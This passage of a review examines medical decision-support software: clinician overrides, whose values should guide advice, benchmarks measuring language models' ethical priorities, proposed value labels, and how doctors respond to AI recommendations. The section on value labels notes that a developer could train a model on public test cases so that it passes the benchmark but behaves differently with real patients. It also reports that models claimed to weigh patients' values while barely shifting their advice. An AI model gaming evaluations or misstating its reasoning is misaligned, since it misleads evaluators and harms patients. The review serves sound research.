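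The finding that skill varies is strong, because it follows from the pattern of diagnoses and missed cases if patients were assigned almost at random. It also held at the 44 sites where the radiologists' patients were most alike. The exact ratios depend on more assumptions, including how errors in radiologists' judgments are distributed and that each radiologist chooses the best threshold for their own skill. As Chan and his co-authors acknowledge, a radiologist who overestimates their own skill would choose a different threshold, and that mistake would appear in the model as a preference. Even their data therefore do not fully separate what radiologists want from what they believe.

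### Overrides as evidence

Clinicians reject a large share of the advice that software gives them. For medication alerts, studies have found override rates between 46% and 96%. Hospitals usually treat overrides as a failure of the software or of the clinicians. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), by Singh, Gupta and colleagues at the company Altitude, proposes using them as training data, much as AI companies use people's ratings of chatbot answers.

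The main example is a 67-year-old patient with heart failure. The software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospitalization for heart failure by about 26%. An experienced doctor checks the patient's test results and accepts the recommendation. A nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on the drug refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. A third clinician accepts the recommendation without much thought, as she does with 95% of recommendations. Only the first clinician's choice gives much evidence about whether the drug is right for the patient, but a simple count would record two votes for the drug and one against.

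Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types: missing information, a different clinical judgment, workflow, local protocol, and lack of skill or confidence. No type is specifically for patients who weigh the results differently, and "a different clinical judgment" could cover both a clinician's good reason and a mistake. The table separates these cases and lists evidence that could help a designer recognise each.

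| Reason for the override | Example | Evidence that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Different values | The patient would rather risk a hospital stay than take another daily drug | The patient's priorities, recorded before the software gives its advice |
| Private information | The patient admits to not taking the drugs listed in the record | The clinician's stated reason, and whether overrides stop once the record includes the fact |
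| Error by the software | The patient's potassium is too high for the recommended treatment | Experienced clinicians reject the same advice for similar patients |
| Error by the clinician | The clinician misreads a kidney test | Independent reviewers with the same record agree with the software |
| Lack of confidence | The clinician has never started this drug | The clinician rejects this kind of advice for most patients, but accepts it when given a dosing guide |
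| Habit or workload | The clinician has no time to explain the drug | Overrides rise on busy days, or the patient gets the drug at the next visit |
| Local rule | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | A written protocol, and similar overrides by everyone at the clinic |

Only the first of these is evidence about the patient's preferences. The others call for better records, a corrected model, training, more staff or a change in the rules.

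Asking for a reason is the most direct way to tell them apart, but clinicians who handle dozens of recommendations an hour will click whichever reason closes the window fastest. A designer could instead ask for a proper explanation in a small random sample of cases. The sample should include accepted recommendations, since a recommendation can itself influence a clinician to agree.

Singh's team would train one model to estimate the value of each treatment and another to estimate each clinician's capability, from 0 to 1. The training gives more weight to capable clinicians:

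weight = β₀ + β₁ × capability

This is meant to prevent what the team calls suppression bias. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians reject the heart drug because they lack the confidence to prescribe it, and the other 15 accept it. If the software gives every response equal weight, it learns to stop recommending a good drug.

The correction has to be large to work. If training acts roughly like a weighted vote, each of the 15 must count more than 35/15, or about 2.3, times as much as each of the 35. With β₀ and β₁ both equal to 1, a clinician with a capability of 0.9 has a weight of 1.9 and one with a capability of 0.2 has a weight of 1.2. The ratio is only about 1.6, so the software would still drop the drug.

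A more basic difficulty is that the software would rate clinicians as more capable when its own model of good treatment predicts their choices well. A clinician who accepts nearly every recommendation would therefore look skilled. If a doctor overrides recommendations because patients have unusual priorities, the software would rate that doctor as less capable and learn less from those overrides, even though they carry information about values.

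Singh's team recognises the circularity and proposes checking the trained model against patients' later health. This can expose some errors if the analyst accounts for confounding, but it can't settle a disagreement about values. A patient who declines the drug to avoid its side effects and later goes into hospital may still have made the right choice for themselves. The team also warns that once the software stops recommending a treatment, clinicians can no longer accept it, so nothing in the new data would show that dropping it was a mistake.

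The proposal also includes the hospital's payment contract in its definition of a treatment's value. This could help explain why clinicians at different organisations make different choices. But if the software then recommends whatever scores highest under the contract, it builds the payer's interests into advice for the patient. Altitude has not yet reported results, so it is unclear how well the method works in practice.

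### Whose preferences should count

Even designers who knew exactly what everyone wanted would still have to decide whose wishes the software should follow. Mulley and his co-authors argue that advice should rest on what the patient would choose if fully informed and confident enough to decide. *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (2026), a Star-Telegram opinion article by two physicians, one of whom works for Microsoft, takes a similar view. It describes a retired teacher who arrived frightened after a symptom checker had favoured an invasive heart procedure. The patient wanted to travel to see grandchildren and avoid a long recovery, and medication suited those goals better. Despite the article's title, software could have asked the patient about these goals.

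Doctors and designers have to partly imagine what a patient would want if informed, so they may attribute their own preferences to the patient. For this reason, another position is that the patient's actual wishes should decide, even if they seem unwise. Medical ethics broadly accepts this for refusals, so an adult who understands the consequences can turn down treatment for any reason. Mulley and his co-authors try to limit the risk of misreading the patient by having the doctor repeat the patient's priorities back, make a recommendation, and ask whether it feels right.

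Most accounts of medical ethics allow clinicians to refuse a patient's request for something they consider harmful. This limits the options, but it doesn't give the clinician's weights priority in choosing among acceptable ones. Other people may also have a stake. Needless antibiotics help bacteria become resistant, which harms future patients, so a health service might reasonably set a higher threshold than Anna would. Chan and his co-authors judge policies this way, using one ratio for society as a whole.

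When the outcome affects only the patient, the case for using the patient's weights is strong. Training and experience help a doctor estimate what will happen, but they don't show how much this patient would mind it. If a designer also includes other people's interests, the software should show them separately so that the patient and doctor can see how they changed the advice.

Averaging everyone's preferences can overrule the patient, even if it looks like a fair compromise. Suppose Ben's doctor considers a missed case four times as bad as needless treatment. The average of their ratios is 2.5 to 1, which gives a threshold of 29%, so at a 30% risk the software would recommend antibiotics even though Ben's own weights favor going without them. The doctor may have good reasons for the higher ratio, such as having seen complications Ben has never heard of. In that case, the doctor should explain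 those reasons and ask Ben again.

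## The value priorities of language models that give medical advice

A reviewer can ask who chose a fixed threshold in a piece of software, but a general-purpose language model has no such number to inspect. Its developer may never have considered how it should weigh a patient's refusal against the benefit of a treatment, yet it still answers when asked. Researchers have to study its answers to find out which values its advice favours.

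Yu and colleagues explain how such a model can acquire priorities that nobody specified. The developer first trains it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and the choice of text affects what it learns. Hired contractors then write example answers and rank the model's own, and further training makes the model's answers more like the ones they preferred. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, about 40 contractors did this work. If such a team tended to prefer answers that recommended action over those that recommended waiting, the model could come to favour active treatment, even if none of the examples were about medicine.

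Whoever writes the prompt can shift the advice. In 2024, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a short 14-year-old boy in three separate sessions. It strongly recommended growth hormone when writing as his endocrinologist, refused to pay for it when writing as his insurer, and told him he didn't need it when writing as his parents. The medical facts were the same each time, but two of the prompts specified the conclusion by telling the endocrinologist to request approval and the parents to discourage their son. The example shows that the model could argue for different parties, but not which of them it would favour without instructions.

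Giving a model sample decisions as guidance can move its choices further from the decision maker's. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a test by Isaac Kohane, the editor of NEJM AI. He judged which patient should have priority in each of 200 simulated pairs, then gave the same pairs to three models. When he added sample decisions, GPT-4's choices moved closer to his own, but Claude's moved further away.

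*MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested written ethics policies that a hospital might add to the instructions a model receives before every conversation. It gave ten open-weight models 400 clinical dilemmas with and without such policies. A policy based on World Health Organization guidance produced the best overall score for eight of the models, but it cut Llama-3-8B's score from 1.57 to 1.25 out of 2. A policy based on "first, do no harm" lowered scores for respecting patients' choices in eight of the ten models, though only slightly in some.

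The models graded one another's answers in this study, and they gave credit for discussing a principle as well as for acting on it. The scores may therefore reflect what the models discussed more than what they recommended. Still, a designer can't assume a policy that works for one model will work for another. Testing on 30 dilemmas picked the same policy as testing on all 400 about 90% of the time, so checking a new model need not take many dilemmas.

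### Inferring priorities from choices

Researchers can measure values with vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients. They write each vignette so that two options are medically reasonable but favour different values, then look for patterns in the choices. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* with VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 cases. They used four principles from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting what the patient wants), beneficence (doing what is best for the patient's health), nonmaleficence (not causing foreseeable harm) and justice (treating patients fairly and sharing resources fairly among them).

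In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator and has severe bleeding in the brain. She could survive, but perhaps with severe disability. Her parents want every life-sustaining treatment, while several clinicians worry that the procedures are disproportionate. Neither a transfer nor a short trial of treatment is feasible, so the choice is between continuing intensive care and removing the breathing tube to provide comfort care.

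GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, using published ones as inspiration. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because the answer depended on medical evidence instead of values. Each remaining case has eight labels, one for each pairing of an option with a value. The label is +1 if the option promotes the value, −1 if it violates the value and 0 if it does neither. GPT-5.2 proposed the labels, and physicians changed some of them in 18 of the 50 cases. The respondents did not see the labels.

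For each value, the researchers subtracted the second option's label from the first's. They called this difference Δ and assumed that it affects the choice as follows:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

The four weights w measure how strongly each value influences the decision maker. In another case, the choice is whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily. Doing so promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. Suppose, for simplicity, that discharge is neutral on all four. If someone's weights are 0.3 for autonomy, 0.5 for beneficence, 0.2 for nonmaleficence and 0.1 for justice, the log-odds of keeping the patient are

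−0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3

This gives a 57% chance of choosing to keep the patient. In practice, the researchers know the choices and work backwards to find the weights that fit all 50 cases best. They then convert the weights to shares that add up to 100%:

share of value v = e^(w_v / 0.262) / sum of e^(w / 0.262) over all four values

They chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision makers. The weights in the example become 23% for autonomy, 50% for beneficence, 16% for nonmaleficence and 11% for justice.

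These shares depend only on the differences between the weights, so adding 2 to all four would leave them unchanged. A 6% share for autonomy means that autonomy influences a model's choices less than the other values do. It doesn't mean that the model follows patients' wishes 6% of the time, or that it ignores them.

### Comparing models with physicians

In January 2026, Chandak and colleagues gave the cases to 12 models, telling each to act as an experienced physician and choose one option. They asked every model about each case ten times, with settings that allowed its answers to vary. Twenty-five US physicians each answered all 50 cases once.

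The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the cases neither option received more than 70% of their votes. But in 82% of cases, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten, and the models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. When the researchers retested ten models without the instruction to choose, the models still recommended one of the options 99% of the time.

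This consistency becomes a concern when many patients rely on one model. A single doctor might also give the same answer ten times, although the study can't check this because each physician answered only once. But if 60% of doctors would keep the psychiatric patient in hospital and 40% would not, patients who see different doctors can receive different advice, and they can ask for a second opinion. If they instead rely on a model that always recommends keeping the patient, they all get the same advice, even if the model's explanation mentions the arguments for both options, as the models' explanations usually did.

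The models' priorities also differed from one another. The table gives the shares for six of them and for the physicians' combined votes.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 44% | 29% | 15% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 22% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 22% | 53% | 5% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 13% | 16% | 32% | 39% |
| Grok 4 | 8% | 43% | 9% | 40% |
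| Kimi K2 | 7% | 59% | 17% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 68% | 12% | 14% |

The last four models were further from the physicians' combined profile than 95% of individual physicians were. They all gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the weight, compared with 44% in the physicians' profile. The other eight models fell within the physicians' range on all four values together. However, six of the 12 models, including two of these eight, gave autonomy less than 17%, the lowest share for any individual physician. No model gave it more than 31%, while one physician gave it 81%.

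The physicians were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, so they may not represent US doctors. Their combined profile also depends on the statistical method. With a second method, their autonomy share rose to 56% and another four models probably fell outside the physicians' range. A model that matches these physicians could still diverge from a patient's objective, since doctors often misjudge what their patients want.

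The labels add further uncertainty. Eight physicians who had helped to build the benchmark labelled the cases again without seeing the original labels. Any two of them agreed on 59% of the labels on average, and most disagreements were about whether an option affected a value at all. When the researchers recalculated the shares with the new labels, the top value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, and the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for two. Just 38 of the 400 labels changed in this recalculation, because the researchers kept the original label whenever the new ones had no clear majority.

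The exact shares and rankings are therefore weak evidence about any one model. The comparison with physicians was more robust. With the new labels, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were still the closest to the physicians, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro the furthest. OpenAI partly funded the study, but the results did not favour its model.

The choice of cases matters too. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026), which involved some of the same researchers, gave 11 models 208 dilemmas about patients with rare diseases. When one option promoted justice, the models chose it between 57% and 70% of the time, and every model had a higher rate for justice than for any other value. In VALUEPRISM, justice came first for only three of the 12 models.

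The two studies used different model versions and measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Their cases also differed. Many rare-disease treatments are extremely expensive, and about 60% of the cases that identified a decision maker named a committee. The GPT models' odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times higher in cases that named an individual. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as deference to whoever has authority. However, they compared different cases rather than changing only the decision maker, so other details of the cases may explain some of the difference. To isolate the decision maker's effect, a researcher could give a model the same case twice, once with a committee deciding and once with the patient deciding.

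### Responding to a patient's preferences

A model's default priorities matter less if it changes its advice once the patient explains what they want. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested this with two vignettes based on US care records. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu added one of 12 statements about the patient's preferences to each vignette, for example that the patient valued quality of life over length of life. In a control version, the patient stated no preference.

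Four models gave a recommendation for each version and rated the recommendation's aggressiveness from 1 to 5. A sensitivity index measured how far the rating moved from the control, as a share of the maximum possible change of four points. For eight of the 12 statements, Basu had also decided in advance whether the statement should make the treatment more or less aggressive.

| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift in points | Sensitivity index | Shifts in the expected direction |
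|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 63% |

Every response from the four models included a statement that the model had considered the patient's values, but the models' ratings changed only modestly. A clinician therefore can't rely on such a statement as evidence that the patient's wishes affected the advice.

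The paper understates the shifts. It describes them as "3% to 7% of the maximum possible shift", but an index of 0.13 to 0.27 means 13% to 27%. The lower figures appear to come from dividing by four twice.

Even the corrected figures are only preliminary evidence. Basu used two vignettes and asked each question once. The models scored their own recommendations without a clinician checking them, so a model could switch from an operation to tablets and still give both a 3. Claude and Gemini also started at 2, so they could move down by only one point when a patient wanted gentler treatment.

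It is also unclear how much the ratings should have changed. A preference should change a recommendation only if it changes which option is best. If the probability of a streptococcal infection is 60%, both Anna and Ben should take antibiotics, even though Anna minds a missed infection far more than Ben does, so a model can take their preferences into account and still give them the same advice.

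VALUEPRISM includes a related test of three models on all 50 of its cases. On repeats of the original vignettes, 3% of answers differed from the model's usual choice. Rewording a statement about values left the figure below 9%, but reversing its meaning, for example by changing which treatment the patient preferred, raised it to 23%. The models were therefore responding to content, not just wording. The test can't show whether 23% is too low, because one reversed consideration shouldn't always outweigh the rest.

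A designer can solve this problem by using cases with an answer that can be calculated. For a sore throat, the vignette could give the probability of infection and state how the patient weighs a missed infection against needless antibiotics:

| Probability of infection | Right advice for Anna (9 to 1) | Right advice for Ben (1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No antibiotics | No antibiotics |
| 30% | Antibiotics | No antibiotics |
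| 60% | Antibiotics | Antibiotics |

A model is failing to use the two patients' preferences if it gives both the same advice at 30%, and it is overreacting to them if it gives different advice at 5% or 60%. The test also works for a policy or prompt meant to make a model more responsive. A test like this would be much harder to build for a case like the premature baby, where nobody can state the probabilities or the parents' weights so precisely.

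Basu tried six prompts that might make GPT-5.2 respond better, using only the chest-discomfort vignette. Telling the model to score each treatment against the patient's values increased the number of shifts in the expected direction from four to five out of eight, as did telling it to disclose its own default priorities. Telling it to list the patient's values first slightly reduced the average shift. None of these differences was statistically significant.

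### Value labels

The article behind the earlier back-pain example proposes that developers disclose these tendencies in a "Values In the Model" label for medical AI tools, similar to a nutrition label on food. According to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, Kohane led the work as part of a project on responsible AI in health care. A doctor who saw the label would know which way a tool's advice was likely to lean. For the man with back pain, the hospital's label might state that its system was set up for fee-for-service care and tends to recommend more tests, and the insurer's might state that its system tends to recommend waiting.

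Developers would supply some of this information, such as any viewpoint they designed the system to adopt. The rest would come from testing the system on a large library of vignettes that patients, clinicians, insurers and others had also answered. The label could then show, for example, that a system's recommendations usually match the answers of most insurers but not those of most patients. Because the tests measure what a system recommends, they could reveal a tendency that no sponsor paid for and no developer intended.

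Labels would need frequent updates. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.2, on the same 50 cases. Its share for autonomy was 12%, up from 6% for GPT-5.2, and its share for justice was 6%, down from 14%. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six cases, and the overall profile had moved just inside the physicians' range. A label from January would have been wrong by July, and developers have released newer models since. A hospital can also change a system's behaviour by editing its instructions, so the label would have to describe the product as the hospital uses it, not just the underlying model.

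Test cases can also leak into training data. The VALUEPRISM cases and the physicians' answers are public, so other researchers can check the work, but a developer can also train a model to match those answers. Such a model might answer like the physicians on the test but behave differently with real patients. Testers could keep some cases secret and replace the library regularly, as the label's proponents suggest, although new cases make it harder to compare labels from year to year.

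A more basic objection is that a patient may not share a group's majority view. In another of the article's examples, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses supplements. Asked whether to place a feeding tube against her will, 53% of clinicians gave priority to preventing harm and 47% to her autonomy. A label that reported agreement with the majority would hide how close the vote was. Polling patients instead of clinicians would not make the label more informative, because this woman might be in the minority.

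Labels could still help a hospital choose between products or notice that a system leans towards an insurer's priorities. To help an individual patient, they would also need to show how reliably the system changes its advice when the patient's preferences favour a different option. Basu's results suggest that this reliability varies between models, but two vignettes are too few to produce a figure for a label.

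## How clinicians respond to recommendations

Software can give the best advice its data allow and still leave patients worse off, because a clinician decides how to use it. The clinician may follow the advice despite having better information, or reject it when it is right. Testing the recommendations alone cannot reveal either problem.

### Fear of blame

Suppose the software recommends antibiotics for Ben based on his records, without information from a throat exam. His doctor examines him and puts the risk of infection at 30%, below the 50% threshold for treatment, so Ben should go without. But if the doctor overrides the software and Ben turns out to be infected, a manager or lawyer may ask why, while probably nobody will ask about antibiotics he didn't need.

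McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model decisions of this kind. Advice normally works by changing what a doctor believes. In their model it also changes the doctor's preferences, because a mistake costs the doctor more when it goes against the advice. As before, H is the cost of needless treatment and B is the cost of a missed case. If missing a case after advice to treat costs the doctor an extra D, the doctor's threshold after that advice is

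H / (H + B + D)

For Ben, H and B are both 1. If D is 3, the threshold for prescribing antibiotics falls from 50% to 20%. The doctor therefore prescribes them at a risk of 30%, against Ben's interests and the doctor's own medical judgment.

Loss aversion could have a similar effect without any threat of blame. People tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, and a doctor may see a result as a loss if it is worse than what following the advice would have brought. If such losses weigh twice as much as equal gains, the doctor's threshold for treating Ben is 33% after advice to treat and 67% after advice not to.

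The distortion can outweigh the benefit of the advice. Suppose 100 patients with Ben's weights have records that suggest a 55% risk of infection. The software recommends antibiotics for all of them, which is right given their records. An examination would separate them into 50 patients with an 80% risk and 50 with a 30% risk. In this example, the examination also gives the doctor all the information the software uses, so the advice adds none.

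| | Needless antibiotics | Missed infections | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor without the software | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Doctor with the software and a threshold of 20% | 45 | 0 | 45 |

A doctor who felt no pressure to follow the advice could disregard it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that without this pressure, advice that the doctor interprets correctly never makes decisions worse on average. When the doctor does feel pressure, there are situations in which any advice is worse than none.

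### Withholding advice in uncertain cases

If the software had made no recommendation for these 100 patients, the doctor would have made 25 errors instead of 45. Withholding the recommendation loses little here because an estimate of 55% barely favours either option, and what the doctor sees can easily change which one is better. For patients with a 95% risk, an examination might separate those at 98% from those at 92%, but antibiotics are right for both groups, so pressure to follow the recommendation does no harm. A designer may therefore do better to withhold recommendations when the estimate is least certain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if withholding a recommendation puts no pressure on the doctor, some rule that includes this option does at least as well as both the doctor alone and the software alone.

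The designer can also make the software recommend an option less often if doctors follow that recommendation too readily. For example, if doctors follow advice to treat too readily because they fear missing a case, the software should require a higher risk before giving that advice.

Even without such pressure, the best advice can differ from the best decision. In one of the paper's examples, the doctor and the software each have half the relevant information. If a missed case is nine times as bad as needless treatment, software acting alone should treat everyone whose risk is above 10%. If it advises the doctor instead, it should recommend treatment only above 50%, because dividing the patients into two equal groups gives the doctor the most useful information.

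Showing a probability instead of a recommendation may not remove the pressure, since a doctor can read a high risk score as an instruction to act. The software could also withhold middling scores, but this would make decisions worse if doctors were using those scores well. The paper cites a study in which recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions, but it does not measure D for clinicians, which a designer would need to know before withholding recommendations or scores.

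The designer would also need to know the patient's threshold. Withholding recommendations for risks between 40% and 60% might suit Ben, but it would leave Anna without advice in cases where antibiotics are clearly right for her.

### Designing advice around the clinician

Advice to treat makes no difference to a patient whose doctor would have given the treatment anyway. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) therefore sort cases by what the decision maker would do with and without a recommendation.

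| Response | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Ignore | Makes the same decision whatever the software recommends |
| Comply | Follows the recommendation, whichever it is |
| Defy | Does the opposite of the recommendation, whichever it is |
| Change | Makes one decision without a recommendation and the other with any recommendation |

A recommendation to treat is useful if treatment would benefit, on average, the patients whose doctors would treat them only because of the recommendation. Designers usually estimate the average benefit among all similar patients, which can be quite different.

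The researchers tested this idea in an online game in which 1,083 participants each made hiring decisions about 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All the engineers were good hires, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Either piece of information alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right.

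One algorithm recommended hiring an applicant if at least half the applicants with the same personality type were good. Another, the "complementary" algorithm, left engineers out of this calculation, assuming participants would hire them anyway. The two algorithms gave different advice for only one of the five personality types.

| Advice | Correct decisions | Decisions against the advice |
|---|---|---|
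| None | 69.5% | – |
| Standard algorithm | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary algorithm | 81.6% | 25.6% |

Participants overrode the better adviser more often, usually because they correctly hired engineers it had recommended rejecting. A hospital that chose software by its low override rate would have picked the worse adviser. Two other algorithms made no recommendation about some personality types, and participants using them scored 78.8% and 80.1%. In theory, one of these should have led to the best decisions, but participants may have found it too complicated.

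This setting was unusually favourable because the designers knew exactly what participants could see, and participants could look up the algorithm's rules and the full mix of applicants. A hospital has only records of what doctors did without the software. Designers can't tell from these records when doctors would follow the advice, and that may change with each new version of it.

To make the problem manageable, McLaughlin and Spiess assume monotonicity, meaning that a recommendation can move someone towards the recommended option but never away from it. This rules out "defy" and "change". The assumption is reasonable for advice that people trust, but McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that it would make sense to defy some rules, such as one that recommends bad applicants. The assumption is therefore least safe for misaligned advice. For example, a doctor who is undecided about a scan and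 knows that the hospital profits from scans might take a recommendation to scan as a reason to wait.

A trial that randomly withholds the software's advice can detect some defiance. If doctors order fewer scans when the software recommends them than when its recommendation is withheld, the advice must be causing some doctors to skip scans they would otherwise order. If doctors order more scans, a few could still be defying the advice while a larger number follow it.

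A second assumption is that advice affects the patient only through the recorded decision. This fails if, for example, a doctor who reluctantly follows advice to prescribe a drug starts it later or monitors the patient more closely.

### Partial acceptance of sepsis advice

Many treatment decisions have more than two options, so a clinician can accept part of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while choosing fluids and vasopressors for four patients with sepsis. For three of the patients, the clinicians saw advice from the AI Clinician, the reinforcement-learning system described earlier. The researchers chose moments when its advice differed from common practice.

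Seven clinicians ignored the advice. Twelve "negotiated" with it, for example by accepting the vasopressor but giving fluids first. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. Clinicians chose the same overall treatment as the system 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% when they didn't, so most of the apparent acceptance would have happened anyway. Counting agreements would also miss the partial changes.

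A larger experiment by some of the same researchers tested whether such responses lead to good decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) recruited 228 US critical care physicians, who each treated four to six difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans. Five sepsis experts had already rated how likely each plan was to help or harm the patient, without seeing the software's advice.

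The software found similar past patients and favoured the treatments with the lowest death rates among them. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see its advice in one of three forms and withheld it for one case per physician.

| Form of advice | Physicians chose a top-rated plan | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
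| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than the list of options to avoid, but its advantage over no advice could be due to chance (p = 0.077). More strikingly, physicians' decisions were much better than the advice they saw.

The researchers separated cases in which following the advice would have improved decisions from those in which it would have worsened them. They also counted "adjacent" plans, which matched the recommendation on either fluids or vasopressors and were one step away on the other.

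| Plan chosen | Without advice | With one recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended plan | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| An adjacent plan, when the advice was good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| An adjacent plan, when the advice was poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

Physicians did not switch to the recommended plan significantly more often when it was good than when it was poor, so some of them accepted bad advice. But when the advice was poor, others seem to have adjusted it by choosing a plan adjacent to the recommended one, and adjacent plans were far more likely to be top-rated than plans further away. The increase in adjacent choices after poor advice could by itself be due to chance (p = 0.09), but it differed clearly from the change after good advice. Part of that difference may have arisen because some physicians who would have chosen an adjacent plan switched to the recommended one when it was good.

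Physicians responded less selectively to the other two forms of advice. When given options to consider, they chose one of them 38.5% of the time, up from 15.6% without advice, and the rate did not clearly differ between good and poor advice. When the software warned against good treatments, the share of physicians choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The researchers had expected these less directive forms to protect physicians' independent judgment.

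Advice that disagreed with physicians may have helped by making them reconsider the case. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision", and said this led them to think about the patient for longer. This resembles the pressure in the 2022 model, but here it led to reflection and possibly also to obedience. This explanation is tentative because only seven of the 158 physicians who left comments said the advice made them think harder.

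The experiment used only six cases, all chosen because they were difficult, and relied on experts' ratings rather than patient outcomes. It still shows that evaluating software as if doctors always follow its advice can be badly misleading, even when the advice itself is evaluated correctly.

### Comparing the clinician, the software and both together

A trial needs to compare the clinician alone, the software alone and the clinician with the software to show what the software's advice contributes. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that reported all three. The person with the software did best in only 16 of them.

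Hospitals can rarely let software make decisions alone, so researchers have to estimate how well it would do. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a randomised trial in Utah, where judges decided whether to require cash bail from people who had been arrested. For some defendants, the judge saw a risk score and a recommendation. The dataset covers 9,855 cases.

Showing the recommendation raised the share of cases in which the judge agreed with it from about 42% to 48%. Whether this was an improvement depends on whether it is worse to demand bail from someone who would not have committed a crime or to fail to prevent one, and by how much. Imai and colleagues therefore require the analyst to state how bad each error is, then calculate the expected utility of the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. Different values for the errors could change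 which of the three does best.

Randomisation makes the two groups of judges' decisions comparable, but it doesn't show how the score would have performed alone. For cases where the judge and the score disagreed, the researchers have to predict what would have happened if the judge had followed the score, using similar defendants for whom the judge did make that choice. This assumes that the data include everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome. The assumption is plausible in Utah because judges decided from files, without a live hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files. It is much less plausible for a doctor who can see how ill a patient looks.

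The length of a trial matters too, because people change as they get used to software. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with this. They define four effects, which a hypothetical set of error rates can illustrate:

| Doctor's experience with the software | Wrong diagnoses |
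|---|---|
| Has never had it | 20% |
| Has it for the first time today | 14% |
| Has had it for six months | 18% |
| Had it for six months and lost it today | 23% |

The immediate effect is a fall of 6 percentage points in the error rate. The habituation effect is a rise of 4 points, perhaps because doctors have stopped checking the advice or begun to dismiss it. Together they give the global effect, a fall of 2 points compared with never having had the software. The skilling effect is the change in doctors' unaided performance after using the software, here a rise of 3 points in the error rate.

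A trial that randomises patients instead of doctors can confuse these effects, because the software has already changed the doctors who treat the comparison patients. Suppose that seeing advice for half their patients changes doctors as much as seeing it for all of them. After six months, the trial would compare an error rate of 18% with advice to 23% without it and show a benefit of 5 percentage points, although the software reduces errors by only 2. The Utah trial randomised defendants, so the same judges decided with and without the score.

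Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Some doctors have the software throughout, some never have it, some gain it at different dates and some lose it at different dates. This lets researchers estimate all four effects. If they only need the global effect, giving the software to a random half of doctors can produce a more precise estimate with the same number of participants.

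### When to override the software

A doctor's intention can contain information that the patient's records lack. In *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024) propose asking doctors what they intend to do before giving them advice, then using the answer as additional information about the patient. Asking first also captures the doctor's view before the software's advice can influence it.

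In this example, three kinds of patient might go to intensive care or stay on a ward. The software can distinguish the kinds, but within each kind, doctors would send half the patients to intensive care based on information the software doesn't have. The figures are hypothetical survival rates.

| Patients | Doctor intends intensive care: survival there / on the ward | Doctor intends the ward: survival in intensive care / on the ward | Best rule |
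|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 90% / 70% | 85% / 80% | Intensive care for everyone |
| Second kind | 85% / 70% | 88% / 95% | Do what the doctor intends |
| Third kind | 75% / 80% | 90% / 82% | Do the opposite |

For the second kind, software that used only the records would recommend intensive care for everyone, and 86.5% would survive. If doctors overrode it whenever they preferred the ward, 90% would survive. For the first kind, the same overrides would cause more deaths.

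Researchers could get such numbers from a trial that randomly assigns patients to intensive care, the ward or the doctor's choice. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example that combined a trial with records of patients' choices.

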